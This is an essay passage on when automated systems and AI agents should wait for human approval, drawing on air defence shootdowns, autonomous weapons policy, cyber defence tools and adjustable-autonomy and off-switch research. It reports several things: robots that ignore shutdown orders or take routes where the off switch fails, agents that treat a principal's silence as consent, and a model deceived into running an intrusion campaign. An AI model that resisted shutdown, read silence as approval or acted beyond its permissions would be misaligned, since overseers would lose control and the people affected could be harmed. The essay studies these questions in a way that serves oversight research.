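Air defence crews need rules they can apply more quickly, because an airliner covers about eight miles a minute and a missile far more. American doctrine gives them three weapons control orders. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. A commander can change the order over the radio as the danger rises or as friendly aircraft come through. A crew may fire at an unidentified aircraft under weapons free, but under weapons tight they may do so only if it seems to be attacking them.

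Suppose an American destroyer is under weapons tight in international waters, off a coast where tensions are high, and has lost its link to headquarters. Its radar picks up an aircraft 40 miles away, flying towards the ship at 450 knots. Nobody on the aircraft answers the radio, and its transponder is not sending out an identity code. The aircraft will be overhead in just over five minutes.

The captain may not shoot it down as an enemy aircraft, because his crew haven't identified it and nobody has declared its country's forces hostile. Losing the link doesn't change that. He may still fire in self-defence, but only if the aircraft shows hostile intent.

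The rules that the Department of Defense released list things to consider before firing at an aircraft. The aircraft may be hard to identify by eye or electronically, and there may be civilian aircraft nearby. The pilot may be defecting, lost or in distress. A hijacker may have taken control, or the aircraft may have no pilot. The crew should try to identify the aircraft by any available means, such as radio or a comparison with filed flight plans. If a friendly fighter is close enough, its pilot should take a closer look, taking care not to startle anyone. Censors removed the examples of hostile intent but left the warning that "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent".

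Two minutes later the aircraft is 25 miles away and descending. The pilot might be preparing to attack, or the engine might be failing. The captain has to judge whether the descent is real, why the pilot is descending, and whether he has time to wait another minute to find out. Waiting will give him more information but less time to act on it. The rules determine which questions he must answer, but he has to rely on his instruments and his crew, who are probably frightened, to answer them.

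### The *Vincennes*

The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* faced almost this problem in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. While fighting Iranian gunboats, they mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used, and was climbing along a commercial route.

The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the flight correctly. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. But a sailor reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s, probably because his equipment was still set to the area around the airport and had picked up a military aircraft there. Others said the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Fogarty's team concluded that stress and fixation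 on the expected attack had probably led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

The errors, then, arose mostly as information passed from the instruments to the captain. The automated system's displays contributed, because operators had to compare altitude figures on a small screen over time to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or diving. Fogarty's team recommended improving this. Later analysts found another possible cause. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have read the wrong altitude.

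The rule is harder to blame. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* a year earlier and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy had since stressed that captains did not have to wait for an attack before firing. Captain Will Rogers believed a fighter was diving at his ship, and he could lawfully have fired if one had been. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Still, captains who may fire on apparent intent depend more on accurate reports, and whoever loosens the rules this way accepts that more of the mistakes will kill innocent people.

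Rogers also got approval during the encounter. He told the commander of the American task force in the Gulf that he meant to engage the aircraft if it came within 20 miles, and the commander agreed but told him to warn it first. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. The commander had only the *Vincennes*'s account, so his approval was not an independent check on the ship's mistake. The captain of the USS *Sides*, a frigate nearby, had tracked the aircraft himself and judged that it was no threat. The engineer's colleague would likewise provide no independent check by approving a deletion based only on the agent's account.

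### The Patriot shootdowns

Automation played a larger part in 2003, when US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were very broad, covering such missiles from all over the world, although the Iraqi threat was much narrower. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to headquarters and no wider picture of the air around them. They believed that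 a missile was coming at them and that they had about a minute to act, so they fired in self-defence.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also found that the rules of engagement for missiles of this kind did too little to stop a battery from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and firing in self-defence. Even a crew under weapons hold may defend themselves, so a strict weapons control order gives an aircraft little protection once a computer has relabelled it as an incoming weapon.

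The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the F/A-18 case in *Army of None* (2018). A ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, though there was no missile, and the command post told a battery to bring its launchers to ready. Nobody had ordered the battery to fire, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as it could. The people in charge had lost track of what their order would cause.

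The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the identification system had performed poorly, that air defence units had shared too little information, and that the Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. The board called for more operator involvement and control. Automatic operation would have made sense against the heavy missile attacks the Patriot was designed for. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and the enemy fired few missiles, so even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft. A trigger that works well in one setting can work poorly in another where real threats are scarcer.

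Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, argues in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that supervision of this kind is often a formality. If a machine can finish an action before its supervisor can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, and the commander answers for a decision he never made. Oktenli wants systems to pause before any high-stakes action and abort if approval doesn't come in time. They could still take low-stakes, reversible actions alone.

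His rule would probably have saved both aircraft. But if a missile really had been heading for the crew in Kuwait, aborting could have killed them. Oktenli's main example is a strike on a target, where doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. Shooting down an incoming missile is both irreversible and urgent, which brings back the always/never dilemma.

### When the link to a weapon fails

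Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012, and its last published revision is from January 2023. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets that an operator has chosen. The 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement.

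In the directive's 2012 version, the Department of Defense told developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorised human operator has already selected them. The 2023 revision kept this rule in substance. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little practical difference.

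Under this provision, a drone that loses contact may still go on to hit the target its operator chose. The provision also doesn't cover weapons that the Pentagon has approved as autonomous, which may select targets whether or not the link works. Such weapons normally need approval from senior officials first. The 2012 text exempted human-supervised systems that defend a crewed base or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems don't select humans as targets.

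The directive's limits on time and area matter more when a weapon is out of contact. A weapon must be able to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it has to stop, and its authority expires automatically.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in use. A change of policy or a crew under pressure could therefore lead to fully autonomous use without any change to their design.

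On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Yearly review is a sensible answer to the problem that let the order to strike China survive until 1968, if the reviewers are free to question the assumptions. The deadline fell on 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 version appears to be the latest one available to the public.

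Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, raised concerns about the update in a letter to the defense secretary. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong people, because such an incident could lose the United States its access to foreign bases. If an enemy can fool a weapon's sensors, it can use the authority the weapon was given in advance to harm the side that gave it.

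The Pentagon is pushing hard in the other direction. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that it took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to drop its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives October 2027 as the target for the command's first operational capability.

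### Drones under jamming in Ukraine

Operators of small attack drones in Ukraine routinely lose contact with them. Both armies jam the radio signals that control the drones, and a drone flying low often loses its signal just before it reaches the target. Some operators fly drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Others use terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a target on the video feed and software steers the drone the rest of the way, with or without a signal.

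The gain from autonomous navigation seems to be large. In a 2025 CSIS report on Ukraine's AI-enabled warfare, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of drones at 10 to 20 percent under manual control and about 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. These are field estimates, and nobody has run a controlled trial, but armies are buying the technology in large numbers. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

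Terminal guidance fits the American lost-communications provision, because a person has chosen the target before the link fails. It is predelegation for a very short time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and in that time the operator can't revoke the order if soldiers beside the vehicle raise their hands, or if the software loses the vehicle and locks on to a civilian van behind it. The operator presses the same button whether the kit works from 500 metres or two kilometres out, but delegates considerably more at two kilometres because the risk grows with the distance.

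Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, uses AI to search for and select targets by itself. If so, the drone does what the American provision forbids semi-autonomous weapons to do when they lose contact. The agency's account describes the drone's equipment for choosing targets, but doesn't establish how often the V2U chooses them in combat without a person's help, or how often it chooses wrongly.

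### Blocking an attacker and hitting back

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it gives network defenders no guidance. Like air defenders, they must act fast, but they have many more mild responses to choose from. The Standing Rules of Engagement already favour mild responses to threats to satellites, with effects that are localised, reversible and temporary, and they always let a commander protect a satellite by moving it or turning it off.

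Feaver and Geers similarly argue that advance authority suits network defence better than counterattack. An intrusion can do its damage before anyone has collected evidence or briefed a president, so they expect that some of the response will inevitably be automated. But defenders can block an attack without knowing who is behind it. When malicious code spread through American military networks in 2008, apparently from a USB flash drive, the Pentagon banned such drives worldwide. It suspected a foreign intelligence agency but never established which one.

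Knowing who the attacker is matters a great deal for a counterattack. Attackers usually work through other people's computers, often across several countries, and most investigations end at a hacked machine that the attacker has abandoned, which may also be running part of a hospital. An attacker can also plant false clues so that the victim retaliates against somebody else. The need for speed is a weaker reason to authorise a counterattack in advance, since people still have to do the planning and technical work for a serious one. Feaver and Geers would therefore require firm identification before significant retaliation, but allow simple blocking even when the attacker is unknown.

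If blocking failed and the attack threatened critical infrastructure, they would consider advance authority to hit back, first with a narrow strike on the malicious program running on the attacking computer, and only then by shutting the whole computer down. Each step interferes more with a machine that may belong to an innocent third party. The engineer could likewise let her agent close her shop's connection to a suspicious computer at once, but it shouldn't try to disable that computer, whatever it concludes about the owner.

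Part of their 2017 case for caution is now out of date. They argued that although data moves at close to the speed of light, cyber operations move at human speed, through many steps at which defenders can notice them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its own model had done most of the work in an intrusion campaign against about thirty organisations. People stepped in at only a handful of points, according to Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute. About seven months later the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months.

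Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This weakens any claim that organisations must hand their defence over to software. Many would gain more from installing updates promptly than from giving a program wider powers. But an organisation that has missed an update now has less time to notice an intruder, and attacks are still just as likely to come at night.

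Faster attacks make quick blocking more valuable, but they don't strengthen the case for authorising counterattacks in advance, because identifying the attacker is at least as hard as it was in 2017. Attackers have been pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones, so a sophisticated intrusion is weaker evidence of who is responsible than it used to be.

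### Software that isolates machines and disables accounts

Commercial security products already act without asking. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption can cut a compromised machine off from others on the network and disable a user's account when it detects an attack in progress with high confidence. Staff can see what it did and reverse it. Darktrace, a British security company, lets customers choose whether its software waits for a person to confirm each response or acts alone. They can also schedule this, so that the software needs confirmation during office hours and acts alone at night and at weekends. Such a schedule is predelegation triggered by the clock, for much the same reason as the engineer's note.

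Isolation in Defender avoids one weakness of the drones in Ukraine. An isolated machine loses its ordinary network connections but keeps its link to the security service, so staff can release it remotely. An agent that shut down a server completely might stop the intruder just as well, but someone would have to go to the machine to undo the decision.

Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. An administrator can re-enable a nurse's account in seconds, but by then she may have spent an hour unable to read a patient's records. Isolating the engineer's payment server at three in the morning would stop a thief from using it, but it would also stop every sale until she woke. A test of whether an action is reversible therefore has to count the losses while it lasts, as well as whether it can be undone. Attackers can also exploit these products by making a legitimate account behave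 suspiciously, so that the software locks its owner out.

Organisations can reduce this risk by exempting their most important accounts and machines from automatic action. But those are the ones intruders most want, so the software will wait for a person when a delay could do the most harm. Narrower automatic actions help. For example, the software might block one kind of connection to a critical server and let the server's other work continue.

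In the 2025 intrusions, the attackers persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. A defender's AI agent could be deceived in a similar way and accept an intruder's explanation for disabling an alarm. Oktenli adds that a harmful operation can consist of steps that each look permissible, such as scanning a machine or opening a file, so checking each action separately can miss it. A rule that lets an agent disable any single suspicious account without asking should therefore also limit how many it may disable in an hour. Otherwise, the agent could lock out the whole company without breaking the rule.

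## When should an agent wait for a person, and when is acting better?

The engineer's note lets her agent rent storage after fifteen minutes without a reply. The right waiting time depends on how likely she is to answer, how much better her decision would be than the agent's, and how much harm each minute of waiting causes.

### The Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the Electric Elves, office agents that ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used heavily from June to December 2000. Each person's agent tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings when the user was running late, ordered lunch and volunteered the user to give research presentations.

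The first version of the agent learned from each user's past answers what to do and when to ask. When it asked, it waited until the user replied, however long that took. Meanwhile, colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The designers therefore had the agent make the decision itself if the user had not replied within five minutes.

This led to mistakes of the opposite kind. When the five minutes ran out, Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. Both agents had been right to ask, and five minutes of silence gave them no new information about what their users wanted. Some failures had other causes. Tambe's agent also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples, and another user's agent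 postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The five-minute limit suited only some of the requests. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, an hour to answer one on a handheld device, and two days to decide about a presentation. If a reply is equally likely at any moment, as Scerri and colleagues assume in their calculations, 37 percent of the office requests and 92 percent of the handheld ones would still be unanswered after five minutes.

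### The value of acting, waiting and buying time

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation. It uses the quality of the decision that the human and the agent would each make (Qh and Qa), the probability of a reply at each moment, and the cost of having waited until time t, written W(t). It also includes actions that buy time, such as postponing a meeting by fifteen minutes. With the two qualities held constant and no cost at the start, the expected values are:

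| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | Qa |
| Asks and waits indefinitely | ∫₀^∞ f(t) [Qh − W(t)] dt |
| Asks, waits until time T, then acts | ∫₀^T f(t) [Qh − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Qa − W(T)] |

Here f(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the chance that no reply has come by time T. An agent that waits and then acts gets the human's better decision if the reply comes in time. Otherwise it makes its own decision and incurs the full loss from waiting. Taking a step to gain time also causes some loss, but losses from waiting then build up more slowly.

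For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave values of 14.8 for acting at once, −277 for waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 for waiting and then acting. Postponing the meeting before acting raised the last figure only to 42.05. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first and acting at once both scored 14.6, and postponing cut the value to 7.7. Waiting indefinitely in that case scored about −2 × 10¹⁷, a figure that should not be taken literally because Scerri and colleagues assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. The ranking of the other options is more informative.

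Postponing a meeting to buy time helps most when the user has a moderate chance of replying. If the user will probably answer within a minute anyway, postponing gains little, and if the user is unreachable, the agent disrupts the meeting and still gets no answer. When the designers varied the penalty for disrupting a meeting, the agent asked the user in the most situations at moderate penalties, because it could safely postpone on its own when the penalty was low and safely rule out postponing when it was very high.

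In tests on randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers, the best plan transferred control more than once in 70 percent of cases. When waiting did very little harm, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, it did best to ask, wait briefly and then act. Plans with more transfers were worthwhile when waiting did moderate harm.

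The group then ran agents that planned this way, using a standard method for choosing sequences of actions under uncertainty. Over seven months they monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. The agents never repeated the earlier version's serious mistakes. This is encouraging evidence from daily use, but the users worked in the group that built the system, and there was no controlled comparison. Some users also started arriving a minute or two early in case the agent decided they were late.

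A fixed rule can still be good enough. One of the agents' jobs was to decide when to close the auction for a presentation slot. Because the stakes and the pattern of replies changed little from week to week, Scerri and colleagues could replace the planning software with three lines of code that waited and then acted. The auctions closed within a few hours of the times the planning software had chosen.

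### How long the engineer's agent should wait

Suppose replies arrive at a constant rate r and each minute of waiting loses w. Waiting one more minute gains r(Qh − Qa) on average, so it is worthwhile as long as this exceeds w. The calculation is the same an hour later, so an agent that should start waiting should keep waiting until a reply arrives. Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version: if the losses from waiting don't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the human indefinitely, and setting a deadline doesn't help.

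In practice, a long silence suggests that nobody is there. Suppose the engineer takes ten minutes on average to reply when she is reachable, her decision is worth $10 more than the agent's, and waiting costs 20 cents a minute. If she were certainly reachable, each minute of waiting would gain about $1 and cost 20 cents. But suppose there is also a 30 percent chance that her phone is off and she won't reply at all. After t minutes of silence, the chance that she is reachable is

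0.7e^(−0.1t) / (0.7e^(−0.1t) + 0.3).

This starts at 70 percent and falls to 46 percent after ten minutes. Waiting pays only while it is above 20 percent, because 20 percent of $1 is 20 cents. It reaches that level after about 22 minutes, and the agent should then stop waiting. In general, if p is the initial chance that she is reachable, the best limit is

(1/r) ln [ p/(1 − p) × (r(Qh − Qa) − w)/w ],

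or zero if this is negative.

The limit does not have to be exact for waiting to help. Waiting up to 22 minutes gains $3.66 on average over acting at once, and the engineer's limit of fifteen minutes would gain $3.45. The Elves' five minutes would gain only $1.90, and an hour about $1.99. With a limit of more than about 93 minutes, the agent would do worse than if it had never asked.

If the agent might cause an irreversible loss that the engineer would avoid, her decision could be worth $20 more than the agent's, and the agent should wait about 30 minutes for her. Even if the difference were $1,000, the agent in this model would wait only about 71 minutes, because by then it is almost certain that nobody will reply. So an agent that can only wait or act will eventually make even the decisions it is least fit to make.

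When the losses from waiting jump at a known time, the agent needs a different limit. If the shop loses nothing until the disk fills at four, the agent can wait until shortly before four, leaving enough time for the rental to go through and for a second attempt if the first fails.

### Holding instead of acting

The agent may be able to keep the situation stable until a person can decide. Renting storage lets the decision about the backups wait until morning.

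Suppose the agent knows that she gets up at seven, 250 minutes after it sends its message. At 20 cents a minute, waiting for her would cost $50, far more than the $10 her decision adds. If the agent could hold at no extra charge and cut the cost of waiting to 2 cents a minute, the whole wait would cost $5 and be worth it. If holding had its own charge, it would have to save more than that charge elsewhere, for example by preventing an outage.

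An agent that has a holding option can also compare holding with acting. Suppose that deleting the folder would be right nine times in ten and worth $10 when right, while holding is worth $2. Deleting is then worth an average of $9 minus a tenth of the loss from a wrong deletion. If that loss is more than $70, the agent should hold for as long as the silence lasts, because silence makes it more likely that the engineer is away, but not that the folder is redundant. Losing the only copy of last year's accounts would cost far more than $70, so the agent should never delete the folder on this evidence. It could reconsider if it found a verified second copy, because that would reduce the possible loss.

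Some rules for current agents cover when to ask but not what to do next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends referring a decision to a person if the agent's chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. These are sensible reasons to ask, but the rule doesn't account for the harm that waiting can do. For long tasks, the handbook suggests that the agent pause, notify the person and resume once approved. The first Elves worked in much the same way and left colleagues sitting in meeting rooms. Mirsky and colleagues think that transfer-of-control models could govern today's agents if the models account for reversibility, permissions, uncertain results and whether people are available.

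Waiting isn't always safe, as the case of the Patriot crew in Kuwait showed. An agent that isn't allowed to act still needs a fallback state, and choosing a good one is a separate design problem.

### The off-switch game

The calculations so far assume that the agent wants the better decision to prevail. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when an agent would have reason to let a person overrule it. In their game, a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever benefits the person, but it is unsure how much the action would benefit her. If the robot is switched off, the benefit is zero.

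Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth $10 to her and a 20 percent chance of costing her $20. Acting at once is worth $4 on average. If the robot waits, a person who knows her own interests will allow the action when it helps and stop it when it doesn't, so waiting is worth $8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

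People make mistakes, though. A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

E[π′] measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's real value to her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting if it is unsure and she is discerning, and less if it has a strong view and she often overrules it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while one with too little confidence will be ineffective.

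The game assumes that the person always answers and that the robot loses nothing by waiting. Without those assumptions, the robot's reason to defer depends partly on how likely she is to reply. In the $10 example, if the robot does nothing when she doesn't reply, waiting is worth $8 times the chance of a reply, so it beats acting at once only if that chance is more than half. If the chance is 70 percent and the robot acts after an unanswered request, waiting is worth $6.80, less whatever is lost through the delay.

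Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also explain why silence isn't a refusal. A person's decision to switch the robot off is evidence that the action was bad, but a lightning strike that disables it is not. A sleeping engineer's silence is more like the lightning strike, because it has nothing to do with whether the folder is redundant, so the agent shouldn't treat it as a yes or a no.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

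In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it scores zero:

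| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. This works better because legacy code can at worst fail harmlessly, and because the user then knows that any code she is asked about is modern. So even a perfectly helpful agent with a perfectly rational user sometimes does best by not deferring. Giving the user more information doesn't always make the agent defer more. In a variant of the example, the agent defers less when the user knows her exact version number.

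These results depend on the user and the assistant being able to tell each other very little. If the assistant could say which kind of code it had, the user could choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove this for any agent that can report everything it has observed. An agent asking about a folder should therefore send what it has found along with its request for approval.

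However, people may not treat a question as a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is failing and that the move would probably topple the stack, for an expected payoff of −840. The human operator knows only that there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard and a gain of 430 if the shelf is sound. Her expected payoff is +49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot makes the dangerous move without asking.

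If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it, and asking would be worthwhile. The example also depends on Tong allowing the robot only to go ahead or ask, not to leave the item where it is. A robot that could leave the item there would avoid the accident whether or not the operator was paying attention.

### How recent models treat silence

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, while a person chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. If the agent asks and the person isn't overseeing, the proposed action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati reason that people can't monitor everything, so a person who is unavailable has implicitly chosen not to oversee. A sleeping principal's silence therefore counts as consent. An agent trained with such a principal would also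 learn to stop asking, since asking is penalised and never changes what happens.

Their main theorem covers a game in which the agent's and the person's interests are tied together in a particular way and the person gains nothing just from being asked more often. Under those conditions, if the agent benefits by acting instead of asking, the person can't be worse off. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the pair at first broke safety rules in about 15 percent of cases. They learned to avoid violations entirely while reducing their rates of asking and overseeing from about 50 to 28 percent. A second test used 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and payment services, with language models playing both the agent and the person. The experiments show that two learners can coordinate on when to check, but neither tests what happens when the person is away.

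Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy person. An agent that lacks a detail can search old records, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner. For example, an agent buying parts might ask its manager how long a delivery may take, then calculate shipping costs while it waits. With nothing else to do, it might do better to search previous orders first. The agent should also be able to withdraw a question if it finds the answer before the manager gets to it.

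When several agents have questions for one person, the best order to answer them depends on the whole queue. In one case, the person should answer an urgent question before a less urgent one. If the queue also holds a third question that only she can answer, that order reverses, because the agent with the urgent question will probably find the answer in the records, leaving her free for the third. Across 864 simulated cases, a method that estimates how pairs of questions delay each other had average losses 18 to 31 percent lower than three standard rules for when to ask. This is useful when a principal is overloaded with questions.

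The model is less useful when the person is absent. Wang and colleagues assume that she has the same chance of being available in every period, so a long silence is never evidence that she has gone. They also assume that her answers are always correct. The agents can't go ahead on a guess, because a task stays unfinished until someone finds the missing detail. The model therefore helps an agent decide when to ask and what to do in the meantime, but not when to give up on an answer.

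The assumption that someone will answer matters even more when mistakes are irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, a learning agent must either ask a mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. If the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that also pursue rewards. These agents mostly follow a default method and ask in unfamiliar situations. An agent working overnight will meet some unfamiliar situations while its mentor is asleep, and the guarantees don't cover questions that nobody answers.

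### Errors in the agent's estimates and goals

An agent that calculates its own waiting time has to estimate how good its decision would be. In the example with the 22-minute limit, the engineer's decision was worth $10 more than the agent's. If the agent overrated its own decision and put the difference at $3, it would wait only about a minute and a half. If it put the difference below about $2.86, it wouldn't ask at all. Errors about the engineer's availability matter less in this example. If the agent put the chance that she was unreachable at 50 percent instead of 30 percent, it would still wait about 14 minutes.

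The overconfident agent may also never learn of its error, because if it doesn't ask the engineer, it doesn't find out what she would have said. She can check for such errors by reviewing some of its solo decisions in the morning, including ones that turned out well, and comparing them with what she would have chosen given the same information.

A mistake in the agent's goals is worse, because better estimates won't correct it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) replies to the off-switch result with the example of a robot that has a 10 percent chance of a sign error in its reward function, which would make it count some losses as gains. In half of the cases with the error, the robot ignores an order to shut down and loses 50. This 5 percent chance of losing 50 is an average loss of 2.5, and nobody can gain more than 2 in the game, so no instructions from the human can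 make the robot worth running. The robot still believes it is serving her, and it is uncertain about her wishes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but it isn't uncertain about the faulty part of its reward function.

Carey then adds a hard-coded rule that the robot must shut down when told to. The human can now earn 0.9 on average by stopping the robot whenever it goes wrong. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the off switch doesn't work, a faulty robot takes that route and the average turns negative again.

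*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more broadly that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction, across a class of problems in which the agent can shut down or tamper with its own rewards. It proposes giving the agent separate safety goals that always rank above its task. Under that ranking, no amount of business lost while waiting could justify a deletion the engineer had forbidden. If the agent instead combined everything into a single score, a long enough outage would eventually outweigh any fixed penalty for the deletion.

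An agent that works out what a person wants from her behaviour faces a further difficulty when she is away. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which such an agent would reliably shut down when it should, including that it knows what the human has observed. An agent whose message has gone unanswered usually doesn't know whether the engineer has read it. If it assumes she has, it may mistake her silence for approval.

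The Electric Elves offer a practical compromise, because Scerri and colleagues let users set limits that the planning software had to obey. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required them to ask in certain situations. Ten such rules together excluded 1,180 of the 2,760 situations that the software considered for a meeting, but still left it many decisions. Such limits also help people control who decides, the third demand in Feaver and Geers's trilemma, which an estimate of decision quality leaves out. The engineer could forbid deletion, require the agent to wait at least fifteen minutes before spending anything, and let it calculate whether to wait longer.

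## What do today's AI agents do when nobody answers?

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can run commands, edit files and use the internet from a developer's computer. Like the Electric Elves, both let users set limits, and their makers document what happens when an action needs approval. If the engineer were using one of these agents and didn't answer its request for approval, it might wait, skip the action and carry on, or have a second AI model decide. The outcome would depend on her settings, which she might have left at their defaults.

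### Which actions need approval

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. A sandbox enforced by the operating system limits what the agent can reach, and an approval policy sets when the agent must ask. With the usual settings, Codex edits files and runs commands inside its working folder without asking. It asks before changing files elsewhere, using the network, or using a connected app's tool labelled "destructive".

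Codex would therefore ask before contacting the storage provider, because that needs the network. But it might delete the old backups without asking if they were in its working folder. The sandbox restricts changes based on a file's location, so it would give the only copy of last year's accounts no more protection than any other file in that folder.

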